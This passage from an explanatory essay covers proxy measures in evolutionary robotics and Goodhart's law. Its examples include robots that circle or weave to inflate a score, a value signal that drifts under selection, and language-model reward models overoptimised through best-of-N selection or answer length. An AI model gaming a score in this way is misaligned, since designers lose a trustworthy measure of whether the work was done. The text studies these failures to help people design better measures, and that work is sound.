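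| Functional incremental | A simple ability at first, then harder ones as the designer changes the score | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | A mixture of acting in expected ways and getting some or all of the task done | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | Doing the task in surroundings that the designer makes harder over time | Moderate |
| Competitive | Doing well against other evolving robots in the same arena | Very low to moderate |
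| Aggregate | Completing the task by any means | Very low |

Nelson and colleagues use "behavioural" more narrowly than Floreano and Urzelai do in their fitness space. Floreano and Urzelai count the distance a robot walks as behavioural because it is an effect. Nelson and colleagues call a term behavioural if it measures how the robot acts and aggregate if it measures what the robot has accomplished, so distance walked would be aggregate. To avoid confusion, we can call a score of how the robot acts "detailed".

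Their example of a detailed score is meant to produce obstacle avoidance by rewarding a robot for turning when its front sensors detect something close. Strictly speaking, the robots evolve to turn when their front sensors are active, and the designer has assumed that this amounts to avoiding obstacles. For phototaxis, an aggregate score would reward a robot for reaching the light by any route. If the designer adds a term for the time the robot spends pointing at the light, the score becomes tailored, and it now rewards facing the light even when that isn't the best way to reach it.

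Average closeness, the running example's score, also contains more prior knowledge than it seems to. Nelson and colleagues point out that partial credit for closeness assumes that closer is better, which may be false in a building full of walls and corridors. If a wall separates the robot from the lamp in our 2-metre arena, a robot that spends the whole trial stuck behind the wall, 30 centimetres from the lamp, scores 1 − 0.3/2 = 0.85. A robot that gets round the wall and parks at the lamp, with the same timing and distances as robot A earlier, scores 0.70.

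Detailed and tailored scores are by far the most common in the literature because they give credit for early, imperfect attempts and the designer usually knows something about the task. *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics* (Divband Soorati and Hamann, 2015) compared four of the seven classes in simulations of obstacle avoidance and homing, and confirmed that more prior knowledge can make a task easier. It also concluded that researchers should pay more attention to these classes when they compare studies. Success under a score that already contains half of the solution means less than the same success under an aggregate score.

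The drawback of a detailed score is that selection mostly improves the designer's own idea. If the best way to catch fast prey is to wait for it, a score that rewards pursuit will still produce a better pursuer. Nelson and colleagues therefore think researchers will need some form of aggregate selection to evolve complex controllers without restrictive bias from the designer. Until shortly before their survey, however, most of the field had dismissed aggregate selection because it often fails in the first generation.

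### When every early candidate scores zero

Suppose a robot has to find objects, pick them up and carry them to a nest. An aggregate score would count the objects in the nest at the end of the trial. If the objects are few and far apart, a random controller has almost no chance of delivering one, so the whole first generation scores zero. Selection then has no differences in score to act on, and the second generation is no better than the first. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. Nelson and colleagues describe such a population as "sub-minimally competent", meaning that none of its members can do the task well enough to score above zero.

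Scoring only success can make a search very slow when success is rare. Suppose one random controller in 10,000 would find the lamp and stay there, each generation has 80 controllers, and testing a generation takes 39 minutes. If every generation is effectively a new random sample until the first success, the average wait is 10,000/80 = 125 generations, or about three and a half days. With one success in a million, it is 12,500 generations, or about 11 months. Scoring closeness to the lamp would start to separate the controllers in the first 39 minutes.

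An aggregate score doesn't always fail in this way. In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, Floreano and Urzelai gave a robot a task with two steps. It had to cross a black patch on the floor, which switched on a lamp at the other end of the arena, and then drive to a grey patch under the lamp. The score was the share of the 50-second trial that the robot spent on the grey patch with the lamp on, so a robot that missed any step scored zero. Evolution still produced robots that could do the task, and Nelson and colleagues list the result among the most complex behaviours evolved by the time of their survey. Presumably some early robots crossed both patches in the right order by chance, which is far more likely in a small arena than in a large one.

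If luck is not enough, the designer can divide up the problem. With a functional incremental score, they first select for a simple ability and change the formula once the population has it. But then they have to plan the path that evolution takes as well as its destination, and nobody can guarantee that they will find a workable path for a difficult task. They can also keep the formula and start in an easier environment. Nelson and colleagues suggest another combination, in which a tailored score brings the robots to the point where they succeed occasionally, and an aggregate score then takes over while the robots compete against each other. Because a robot's opponents improve along with it, the task gets harder without any change to the formula. (Novelty search, which rewards behaviour for being new, gives up on measuring progress towards the goal altogether.)

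### The Khepera navigation score

One of the best-known detailed scores comes from an experiment that Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran entirely on a real robot. The robot was a Khepera, a disc 5.5 centimetres across with two wheels and eight infrared proximity sensors. Floreano and Mondada wanted it to explore as much as possible while avoiding every obstacle, and at each step they scored it by

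Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i).

V is the average rotation speed of the wheels, Δv is the difference between the two wheels' speeds, counting backward rotation as negative, and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The three factors in Φ reward speed, straight motion and distance from obstacles. The robot's fitness is the average of Φ over its trial. In fitness space, this score is behavioural, internal and fairly explicit.

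Because the factors are multiplied, a zero in any one of them makes the product zero. A robot that stands still has V = 0. One that spins on the spot at full speed has V = 1, but its wheels turn in opposite directions, so Δv = 1 and the product is again 0. Because of the square root, even a slight turn with Δv = 0.04 lowers the second factor from 1 to 0.8.

Nothing in the formula measures exploration, though. Take two robots that both have V = 0.9 and Δv = 0.04. One drives in a large circle in open space, where no sensor detects anything, and the other drives down a corridor with its nearest wall giving i = 0.3:

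circling: 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72

corridor: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50

The circling robot scores higher, although it ends up going nowhere. A difference of 0.04 gives a wide circle, about 1.2 metres across, assuming that the wheels are as far apart as the robot is wide and that Δv = 1 means full speed in opposite directions. Tighter circles score lower, but with its outer wheel at full speed, a robot on a circle half a metre across would still score about 0.62. The circle has to shrink to about 29 centimetres across before its score falls to the corridor robot's.

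In the original arena, a robot could not score well by circling. The arena was a closed loop of corridor only 8 to 12 centimetres wide. Even in the middle of the widest straight stretch, a Khepera had just over 3 centimetres on each side, and its sensors detected walls up to 4 or 5 centimetres away. Floreano and Mondada note that some sensors were slightly active most of the time. On the same assumptions as before, the largest circle that fits between the walls would score only about 0.18, even if the sensors didn't register the walls at all. Robots had to drive along the corridor to score well, so M rose with the exploration that the researchers wanted.

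In the first generations, most of the robots rotated on the spot, and the best ones crept straight ahead at about 2 millimetres per second. Even this scored above zero, so selection could favour them. By about the fiftieth generation, the best robots drove smoothly round the whole loop without touching the walls. They never used their top speed of 80 millimetres per second and settled at 48 in the clear stretches. The controller updated only every 300 milliseconds, and a faster robot would often have hit a wall before detecting it. Some of the best robots also avoided unfamiliar objects in new surroundings. This is good evidence that they could avoid obstacles, but it doesn't show what another population would have evolved to do in an open room under the same formula.

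In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada later dropped the corridor and the straightness term, which had kept robots from scoring well by spinning. They scored the robot by V(1 − i) in an open arena of 40 by 45 centimetres, and acknowledged that it could do reasonably well by spinning far from the walls. But they gave it a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps and recharged instantly when the robot crossed a black area in one corner. A robot could live for up to 150 steps, and they divided its total score by 150 however long it lived. A robot that spun until its battery ran out could therefore score at most 50/150, or about 0.33, while they estimated that one that kept recharging could reach 0.7.

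After 240 generations over ten days, the best robot crossed the arena in long, nearly straight runs and returned to the charger when its battery fell to about a tenth. The formula rewarded neither straight driving nor recharging. Changing the environment made spinning a poor strategy without adding a term to the score. This approach also had limits. When Floreano and Mondada added obstacles after the robot had learned to find the charger, the best robots could reach it from only a few starting positions, even after almost 1,000 hours.

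### Three scores in three labyrinths

These experiments suggest that the formula and the arena together determine what selection favours, but they didn't vary the two separately. *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*, by Wales, Wells and Meeden of Swarthmore College, varied each separately, using a simulated Khepera robot that had to find its way through a labyrinth. Each labyrinth was a single winding passage without branches. One had only right-angled turns, another also had a dead end, and the hardest had turns of many angles and a passage of uneven width.

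The researchers compared three scores. The sensor-state score rewarded the robot for equal infrared readings on its left and right, on the theory that a robot in the middle of a passage is driving well. It also rewarded speed and straightness and subtracted points for collisions. Evolution kept producing simpler behaviours that scored well but weren't what the researchers wanted, and they patched the formula until, by their own account, it became unwieldy. The behavioural score kept speed, straightness and the penalty for collisions but dropped the requirement to stay in the middle. The task score was the percentage of the labyrinth that the robot covered, which they measured by dividing the floor into squares and counting those it visited.

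Wales and colleagues ran every combination of score and labyrinth four times, with 30 controllers and 300 generations in each run. They then tested the best controller from each of the 36 runs four times in all three labyrinths, and counted a test as a success only if the robot travelled the entire path. None of the three scores measured this directly, so the success rate was an independent check on all three.

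Controllers evolved using the sensor-state score rarely finished. Those evolved with right-angled turns succeeded equally often in all three labyrinths, but one of the four controllers produced all of these successes, so the result may not indicate general skill. Controllers evolved using the behavioural score did best, and most of their successes came from those evolved in the labyrinth with many angles. These performed strongly in every labyrinth, including the one with a dead end, which they had never encountered. Controllers evolved using the task score reliably finished the right-angled labyrinth but did little better than the sensor-state controllers in the other two.

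Wales and colleagues attribute the difference to what each labyrinth required. If every turn is 90 or 180 degrees, a robot can turn by a fixed amount whenever something blocks its way, without checking its sensors as it turns. A robot in a labyrinth with varied angles has to keep checking them, which also lets it turn round in a dead end. Wales and colleagues used the same behavioural score in all three labyrinths, but this more general way of turning was worthwhile only in the one with many angles.

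The experiment is less conclusive about which kind of score is best. Four runs per combination are few, as the single lucky controller shows. The task score was also flawed because its squares were only half as wide as the robot. Some robots wove from side to side to pass through more squares, and others clung to the walls and moved too slowly to finish. A task score based on how far the robot had got along the passage wouldn't have rewarded weaving. Wales and colleagues add that further trials with a longer run, a larger population and a more complex labyrinth gave hints that the task score produced more robust controllers. Every score was given the same 300 generations, so the behavioural score may have won partly because it provided more guidance to the early controllers.

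## Putting the judge inside the agent

In the last section, an experimenter used every score after the trial to choose the next parents. A robot that has to keep learning without an experimenter needs another source of feedback, and its designer may build one in. A value system is a component inside an agent that produces a good-or-bad signal to guide the agent's learning. This signal is still a proxy, and it can fail in a way that an overhead camera can't.

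### Value systems in brains and robots

The idea comes from the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection, which explains brain development by analogy with natural selection. Rohde and Di Paolo (2006), in *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*, illustrate it with reaching. A value system for reaching becomes active when the hand nears its target, and its signal strengthens the connections that took part in the movement. Nothing in the brain has to specify the movement in advance, so animals with arms of different lengths can each learn a movement that suits them.

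The value system has to exist in advance. Sporns and Edelman wrote in 1993, in a passage quoted by Rohde and Di Paolo, that value systems are "already specified during embryogenesis as the result of evolutionary selection". Learning changes the rest of the brain but not the value system, although Sporns and Edelman thought that several value systems might interact. There is some evidence for the theory. Certain groups of cells in the brain stem and the limbic system become active when something important to the animal happens, and influence how connections in the cortex change.

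Pfeifer and Scheier brought value systems into robotics. They argued that an autonomous agent needs "a means of ‘judging’ what is good for it and what is not". They also saw a trade-off between specific and general value systems. A light-seeking robot has little to learn if its signal rewards only one way of turning towards the lamp, but a signal that rewards any change in brightness also rewards driving away.

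In 1997 the developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska asked whether a value system was a "vestigial ghost in the machine", using Gilbert Ryle's phrase for a mind pictured as a separate thing that operates the body. Rutkowska accepted that a value system may work in particular cases, but thought that its built-in criteria made it fragile and limited what could count as good. Rohde and Di Paolo add that many supporters of value systems had rejected an older kind of AI, in which a central program applied fixed rules to its inputs. A value system also applies fixed rules, and it relies on the same sensors continuing to work in the same way.

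A defender could answer that it is much easier to specify when a hand has reached a target than how to move it there. That is an advantage if the signal still indicates success after learning has changed the behaviour.

### A robot that estimates its own success

To study how a value signal might arise, Rohde and Di Paolo evolved a simulated robot that had to move toward lights (phototaxis) while producing a signal that showed how well it was doing. The robot was a disc 4 units across with two wheels. In each trial it faced four to six lights, one after another, at random angles and between 40 and 120 units away.

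The robot had two light sensors, one pointing 60° to the left and the other 60° to the right. Each covered half a circle and was either on or off, so a light at 5 units gave the same reading as a light at 100. The signal, E, was the output of one extra neuron that had no connection to the wheels, and at this stage E did not affect the robot's behavior.

Each generation contained 30 controllers, and the best third became parents. The fitness function was

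F = F_D · F_E + 0.001 · F_D.

F_D measured the phototaxis as roughly the share of the starting distance that the robot had closed, averaged over the trial, with a deduction for turning more in one direction than the other.

F_E scored the signal E by comparing it with two guesses that need no information. The first guess was that the robot's closeness to the light was always average, and the second was that it never changed. If the first guess has a squared error of 10 and E has a squared error of 4, E removes 0.6 of the error. If E also removes 0.4 of the error in the rate of change, F_E is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.49. A signal stuck at the correct average scores zero because it does no better than either guess.

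The small second term in F deals with the bootstrap problem from the last section. Early controllers produce no useful estimate, so F_E is 0 and the product is 0 however well they steer. With the extra term, a controller with F_D = 0.6 scores 0.0006 and one with F_D = 0.3 scores 0.0003, which is enough to rank them. Once controllers produce useful estimates, the product makes up most of the score. If the first controller reaches F_E = 0.5, for example, it scores 0.3006.

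Rohde and Di Paolo also made the worst of a controller's six trials count for about half of its score, which favoured controllers that worked from many starting positions. They began each trial with a dark period of random length. Otherwise the neuron might have achieved a good F_E by increasing its activity on a fixed schedule, because a competent robot gets closer to the light as time passes.

### Why "left good, right bad" works

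Rohde and Di Paolo analysed in detail a robot whose network had no neurons between its inputs and outputs. They chose it for this simplicity and because its way of estimating success was the one that evolved most often. We can work out where the light must be in each case from the angles of the robot's sensors.

| Sensors on | Where the light is | What the robot does | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Almost directly behind, or absent | Creeps forward, turning slightly right | About 0 |
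| Right only | To the right | Turns sharply right | About 0 |
| Both | Within 30° of straight ahead | Drives almost straight, drifting right | About 0.5 |
| Left only | To the left | Turns left | About 0.8 |

By this rule, light on the left sensor is good, and light on the right sensor alone, or no light, is bad. E tracked the robot's closeness to the light surprisingly accurately, even though the rule makes no sense as a definition of success in finding a light.

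Suppose a light appears on the robot's right. Only the right sensor is on, so E is about 0, which is correct because the light is still far away. The robot turns right until the light is nearly in front of it and the left sensor comes on too. It then drives towards the light with E at about 0.5, which is reasonable because the robot is on its way.

As the robot drifts right, the light moves to its left and out of the right sensor's range. The robot then turns left until both sensors detect the light again, and drives on. It approaches in nearly straight stretches joined by short left turns, and its left sensor stays on throughout. Close to the light, the same movement changes the light's direction more, so the straight stretches become shorter and E spends more of its time at 0.8. For example, 200 time steps at 0.5 and 50 at 0.8 give an average of 0.56, while 100 at 0.5 and 150 at 0.8 give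 0.68. When the robot arrives, it circles the light anticlockwise with only its left sensor on, and E stays at 0.8.

The sensors don't measure distance, but as the robot gets closer to the light, its way of steering increasingly keeps the light on its left side only. The signal depends entirely on this steering. A mirror-image robot would be just as good at phototaxis, but it would circle the light clockwise with only its right sensor on, so the same rule would give it about 0 on arrival. A robot that circled anticlockwise 100 units from the light would get 0.8 the whole time.

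Even the original robot's signal sometimes differed greatly from the measured closeness. In one trial, the last light appeared on the robot's left, and E was high although the robot had only just begun its approach. Rohde and Di Paolo consider this a strength of the signal and call it "justified optimism", because the robot would soon reach the light. The optimism was justified, but only because this particular controller successfully steers the robot to a light on its left.

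### When the signal takes over selection

In the second stage, Rohde and Di Paolo used E to guide changes in behaviour, as a value system is supposed to. They started from the same robot but selected on E instead of F. Evolution could change only the strengths of the three connections from the sensors to the motors, while the connections that produced E stayed fixed. Evolution stood in for learning within a lifetime, in line with Edelman's comparison between learning and natural selection.

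Phototaxis deteriorated quickly, although the three strengths changed very little. After 50 generations, the robot avoided the light and drove round it in a large circle.

The table shows why. The original robot loses points while it looks for the light, when E is about 0, and while it drives straight, when E is about 0.5. Any change that keeps the light on the left for longer raises the average. For example, a mutation that weakened the left turn would lengthen each period when the left sensor alone is on, though the robot would approach the light less directly. Selection would keep this mutation and then favour others like it. A wide anticlockwise circle is close to ideal by this rule.

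Rohde and Di Paolo call this semantic drift, meaning a change in what an internal signal indicates when the behaviour it depended on changes. A high E was at first good evidence that the robot was close to the light, but after a few rounds of selection it was mostly evidence that the light was on the left. Di Paolo and colleagues describe a loop in which the signal changes the behaviour and the new behaviour changes what the signal indicates.

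Robot B's circling in the first section was a different kind of failure, because the overhead camera still measured closeness correctly. In semantic drift, the signal stops measuring even closeness, because changing the controller also changes how M relates to the world.

In a related experiment, Rohde and Di Paolo evolved robots in which the estimating neuron could also send signals to other neurons. In some of these robots, phototaxis depended on that neuron, but only because it passed on an inverted copy of the right sensor's signal, which helped the robot turn left when the light went out of that sensor's range. An observer could easily mistake the neuron for a value system, because its activity rose with success and the robot couldn't do without it.

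### Holding the behaviour still

Robots that evolved both skills were clearly worse at finding lights than robots evolved for phototaxis alone. Rohde and Di Paolo first suspected that a robot has to move less efficiently to judge its progress. To test this, they took robots that were already good at phototaxis and then evolved the signal as well. In one condition the robots' behaviour stayed fixed, and in the other it continued to evolve along with the signal.

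They expected the second condition to do better, because evolution could adjust the behaviour to make it easier to judge. Instead, both F_D and F_E were higher on average when the behaviour was fixed. When both evolved together, good solutions kept appearing and then deteriorating. One of the original robots used a form of phototaxis that apparently made estimation impossible, so behaviour has to suit the judge to some extent. But for most of the robots, good phototaxis and good estimation were compatible, and evolution failed to maintain the combination.

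Rohde and Di Paolo's explanation is that the estimate is very sensitive to small changes in behaviour, which would also explain why the signal drifted so fast in the second stage. The search method may be partly to blame. Fixed behaviour leaves fewer parameters to get right, and in a population of 30, mutation can easily spoil the few controllers that get everything right. The result shows that this kind of search struggled to improve judge and behaviour together, but it doesn't rule out that another kind could succeed.

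The experimenters also had trouble with their own measure, F_E. They refined it many times, and its formula grew steadily more complicated, but automated selection still sometimes replaced solutions they considered good with less sophisticated ones. To put a judge inside the robot, they first had to write an external one, with the usual risk that its score would not reflect what they wanted. Rutkowska's phrase "buck passing to evolution" fits this difficulty, because a theory that attributes the value system to evolution still has to explain how selection produced a good one.

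### How far the result reaches

The experiments involve one simple task and a detailed analysis of one robot. The test was also hard on the value system, because E had not been selected for its ability to guide learning. The first stage rewarded E for matching closeness under a competent controller, and a signal that matches closeness there can be useless for comparing other controllers. Di Paolo and colleagues call the deterioration "hardly surprising" given how the signal works. They conclude that a value system isn't guaranteed to work without further assumptions, and one robot is enough to establish that.

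Rohde and Di Paolo go further, calling an embodied value system a contradiction in terms. If the judge is part of the loop between sensors and movement, its own effects on that loop will make it drift. A judge separate from the loop avoids this, but someone has to explain what keeps its meaning fixed while everything around it changes. The dilemma is useful, but a single example of rapid drift doesn't show that every judge inside the loop must drift enough to become useless.

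They also concede that a value system can work if its context is rigid enough, and give a robot by Verschure and colleagues as an example. An engineer can often arrange such a context. For instance, our light-seeking robot could carry a brightness sensor on top that faces in all directions, so that the reading would rise near the lamp whichever side the robot approached from. Learning to steer differently wouldn't change what the reading indicated. Sunlight could still raise the reading away from the lamp, but the designer could discover that by testing the sensor before the robot learned anything.

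A rigid context is harder to arrange in a living body, which grows, ages and replaces its own material. If a change altered what the value system's signal indicated, the rest of the organism would keep following the signal, with no standard of its own for noticing the mistake. A rigid judge also can't produce new values for situations unlike those the animal's ancestors faced.

### A robot that restores its own balance

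Learning doesn't require a separate judge. Rohde and Di Paolo cite experiments by Yamauchi and Beer, and later by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey, in which a single network with fixed connection strengths produced both fast movements and the slower changes that count as learning. Rohde and Di Paolo's preferred alternative, though, is an earlier robot whose connections do change.

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, Di Paolo (2000) built a simulated light-seeker out of neurons that regulate themselves. Each neuron has a target range for its activity. Its connections change only when its activity leaves that range, and they keep changing until the activity returns. The idea comes from W. Ross Ashby's homeostat, a machine that kept rearranging itself until it was stable. The fitness function rewarded both phototaxis and keeping the neurons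 within their ranges.

Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors of the evolved robots, which had never happened during evolution. At first the robots could no longer approach lights. In most cases the swap also pushed neurons out of their ranges, so their connections began to change. After a long period of poor performance, the robots approached lights again. They also recovered from large changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

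Rohde and Di Paolo's robot would do badly in the same test. If someone swapped its sensors, the rules in the table would eventually make it drive away with the light behind it on the right. E would flicker between 0 and 0.8, which would not indicate that the robot was failing.

Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007), in *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, explain why the homeostatic robot recovers. Evolution has linked the stability of the neurons to successful phototaxis, so when phototaxis fails, the neurons usually become unstable. The connections then keep changing until the neurons are stable again, and the new arrangement will "very likely, though not necessarily" restore phototaxis.

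The qualification matters because stability is only a proxy for phototaxis. A robot could settle into a state where it ignores the light but every neuron is within its range, and nothing would then make it change. Something similar must have happened in the minority of cases where swapping the sensors ruined phototaxis without pushing any neuron out of its range. Di Paolo called the results preliminary and said they left questions unsolved.

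The robot may avoid drift because it doesn't try to maximise anything during its lifetime. Its connections stop changing once every neuron is within its range. In Rohde and Di Paolo's second stage, a higher E was always better, so selection kept altering a controller that already worked. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that this feature prevented drift.

Di Paolo and colleagues claim that light has a positive value for the homeostatic robot, and that this value belongs to the robot's whole interaction with its surroundings rather than to a module. They are right that no single part of the robot contains the rule "light is good". But stability and phototaxis are linked because the experimenter's score rewarded both. If it had rewarded stability and avoiding lights, the same neurons would presumably have restored avoidance after the swap, and by the same reasoning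 darkness would have had a positive value for the robot.

The robot's value for light therefore seems to come from the experimenter, even though the robot can restore the behaviour without help. The enactive test that the solar robot failed is a problem for this robot too. Di Paolo and colleagues describe the neurons' tendency to return to their ranges as a minimal case of a self-sustained identity, but the designer chose those ranges, and nothing happens to the robot if its neurons stay outside them. The robot is still interesting as engineering because it can recover from a change its designer didn't anticipate.

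### Bad judges behind good instincts

Evolution can also produce a judge by selecting for how well its owner learns and survives. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated creatures that inherited two neural networks, an action network that chose what to do and an evaluation network that judged how things were going. As *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, evolution set the initial connection strengths in both networks, and the evaluation network's output guided changes to the action network during a creature's life. Births and deaths in the simulated ecosystem followed from what the creatures did, so Ackley and Littman didn't have to write a formula for success.

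The combination worked well enough for Ackley and Littman to conclude that learning and evolution can help each other. But when they studied one long-lived population in detail, they found that an effect they called shielding had contributed to its extinction. They wrote that the action network "apparently shielded the maladapted learning network from the fitness function", a passage quoted by Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues in *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*.

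The passage's example is escaping from carnivores. In a population with no inborn tendency to flee, creatures with good evaluation networks can learn to flee, while those with bad ones probably get eaten, so selection strongly favours good evaluation networks. But it also favours creatures that need less time to learn, and over many generations fleeing may become part of the inherited action network. This is a case of the Baldwin effect, in which learning helps direct evolution towards an inborn version of the learned skill. Once every creature flees from birth, it hardly matters how its evaluation network rates carnivores.

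Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the inborn skill, 80% of creatures with a good judge survive, compared with 20% of those with a bad one. With the inborn skill, the figures are 96% and 95%, so the advantage of a good judge falls from 60 percentage points to 1. Mutations that damage the evaluation network then have almost no effect on survival, so they can accumulate until the network rates a nearby carnivore as good. If the surroundings change and the creatures have to learn again, they will learn from this faulty network.

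In Rohde and Di Paolo's robot, the signal was accurate until learning began to depend on it. Under shielding, the judge deteriorates because the agent no longer needs it to survive. In both cases the agent behaves well at first, so good behaviour is poor evidence of a good internal judge. A designer could get better evidence by removing the inborn skill from a copy of the agent and checking whether the judge can teach the copy that skill again.

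Damoulas and colleagues tried to prevent shielding by giving their simulated agents no inborn actions. The agents inherited only a reward function, which assigned a number to each change in their internal state, and had to learn how to act. Each agent had one or two drives, such as energy, with ten levels from 0.1 to 1.0. An action could raise or lower a drive by 0.1 or leave it unchanged. After at least 10,000 learning cycles, the agent started a test at the lowest level and scored points for reaching the highest level and staying there. For comparison, a second kind of agent inherited the values of its actions directly and didn't learn.

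With one drive and a stable environment, evolution sometimes produced perfect agents, with or without learning. With two drives and a test that allowed no mistakes, evolution without learning had not produced a perfect agent after 50,000 generations. The difference was clearest when the effects of the actions reversed in every generation. The learners adapted, but the non-learners' scores stayed low and unstable. Even when the effects reversed only once every 600 generations, the non-learners' scores dropped suddenly each time.

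In this design, good instincts can't mask a bad inherited reward function, because an agent with a bad one learns the wrong actions and fails the test. But the agents took no harm during their 10,000 cycles of practice, whereas an animal that has to learn about carnivores by trial and error may be killed on its first attempt. An inborn skill is worth having when learning is that dangerous, and it brings the risk of shielding.

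The changing environment also suited the reward function. The reversals changed which action raised a drive, but a full drive was still good, and the reward function measured the drive's level directly. Rohde and Di Paolo accept that a value system can work in this kind of rigid context. If the highest level had become harmful, an agent with the old reward function would still have learned to reach it, and would have harmed itself more reliably with practice.

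## Working out whether a high score still indicates value

Before relying on a measure, a designer can check it against the observer's judgement. Suppose they run 100 light-seeking robots, record each robot's score M, and ask the observer to rate each trial for G. Even if scores and ratings rise together across all 100, the measure may not be safe to select on, because selection keeps only the top scorers and the correlation depends mostly on the others.

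In an extreme case, ninety-nine of the robots score 0.00, 0.01 and so on up to 0.98, and the observer's rating of each one equals its score. The hundredth robot sits in a corner and the observer rates it 0, but it scores 1.00 because the camera has misidentified the lamp as the robot. The correlation between M and G across all 100 robots is still 0.94, but a designer who keeps only the top scorer will choose the robot in the corner.

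The same problem arises in best-of-N selection, a way of getting better answers from a language model. The model writes N answers to a question, a second network called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This resembles one generation of evolution with a single survivor. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of the model's possible answers about half the time. Yet people usually judge reward models by averages over all the answers.

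### Four ways to lose the link

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures by mechanism. In their basic model, a regulator (here, the designer) can't act on G directly and keeps every candidate whose M is above some threshold.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score selects for noise as well as value. If each robot starts its trial at a random spot, those that happen to start beside the lamp will score higher than their value warrants, and they will be overrepresented in the top ten. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, doubts that the original law was about this effect, and the relationship between score and value has indeed not collapsed here. A designer who knows how large the noise is can predict how far the winner's score will overstate its value.

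In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. Sometimes the relationship was only an approximation, good enough for ordinary candidates. Average closeness fails this way once every robot gets near the lamp and some circle it. In other cases, a different process takes over beyond a certain point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. The same problem arises if a designer scores a light-seeking robot by light detectors that reach their maximum reading before the robot gets to the lamp.

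Causal Goodhart requires the designer to intervene in the system. Among robots with identical detectors, a higher reading indicates that a robot is nearer the lamp. If the designer fits more sensitive detectors, every reading goes up but no robot gets closer. The designer could also break the link by acting on a common cause of M and G, or on something between them in the causal chain.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the term "causal Goodhart" more loosely than Manheim and Garrabrant do, treating it as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. In its example, long answers might tend to be good because informative answers are long, so a reward model may learn to score by length and then select long answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this failure causal only if somebody lengthened the answers. They would class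 picking long answers from an existing set as a regressional or extremal failure. They also count evolution as selection, so on their definition the causal failures in evolutionary robotics come from the designer's own changes.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Suppose a contest offers a prize for the highest average closeness, and an entrant sticks a copy of the robot's tracking marker on the lamp. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. An evolving controller isn't an adversary in this sense because it has no stake in its score. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial effects in their experiments either, since their models were too weak for such strategies. They warned against extrapolating their results to models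 capable of them.

### The best of a hundred candidates

Suppose that G has a standard normal distribution across the candidates, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since G = M + ξ, the measure overstates a candidate's value by M − G = −ξ. Suppose also that this overstatement is standard normal and independent of G. Then M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and its correlation with G is about 0.71.

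The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the highest score among 100 candidates averages about 1.41 × 2.5 ≈ 3.5. Value and overstatement have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the winning score, and the winner is worth about 1.8. A candidate picked at random would be worth 0 on average, and the candidate with the highest G would be worth about 2.5. Selecting by score therefore helps a lot, although the winner's score is about twice its value.

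Now suppose that one candidate in a thousand also has a tracking fault, which adds at least 1,000 to its score whatever its value. Fault sizes follow a power law in which, say, a fault twice as large is four times as rare. This makes the overstatement heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. If any of the N candidates has a fault, a faulty candidate wins, and its average value is almost exactly 0. If none has a fault, the winner's expected value is the same as in the normal case. The winner's overall expected value is therefore its expected value in the normal case multiplied by 0.999 to the power N.

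| Candidates | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's value, normal error | Chance of no fault | Winner's value with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 99% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 90% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 37% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | Under 0.01% | 0.0 |

With faults, the winner's value rises at first and then falls back to the population average, while its score keeps rising. A designer who tested 100 candidates would have a 90% chance of seeing no fault, and would find a correlation of about 0.71, as in the normal case.

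The faults don't have to be unlimited in size. Average closeness can't exceed 1, but if a fault gave one robot in a thousand a score of exactly 1, and no other robot reached 1, the results would be the same.

### Which tail is heavier

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn this comparison into theorems. They suppose that the designer keeps a smaller and smaller top share of the candidates by M, and they track the correlation between M and G within that share. If it approaches zero, further selection is useless, and they call this weak Goodhart. If it becomes negative, further selection is harmful, which they call strong Goodhart. All but one of their theorems assume that G and the discrepancy are independent. (They write M = G + ξ, so their ξ is −ξ here, the overstatement.)

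If both are normal, the correlation goes to zero very slowly as the designer selects harder. In the example above, it is 0.71 across all candidates and about 0.30 within the top 1%. The expected value still rises as selection gets harder.

If G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the overstatement has an exponential distribution, the correlation falls to exactly zero and the expected value stops rising once the score passes 1, the highest possible G. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, how far a score exceeds 1 gives no further information about the candidate's G.

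If the overstatement follows a power law instead, the correlation becomes negative. Suppose its density falls as the fourth power of its size and the designer keeps candidates that score above 10. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula, the worthless candidates among them (G = 0) score 15 on average, and the best ones (G = 1) score 14.5. A worthless candidate needs an overstatement of at least 10 to pass, while one of the best needs at least 9. Under a power law, the larger this minimum is, the further the average lies above it. As selection gets stronger, the expected value of the survivors rises, then drops sharply and returns to what it would be without selection.

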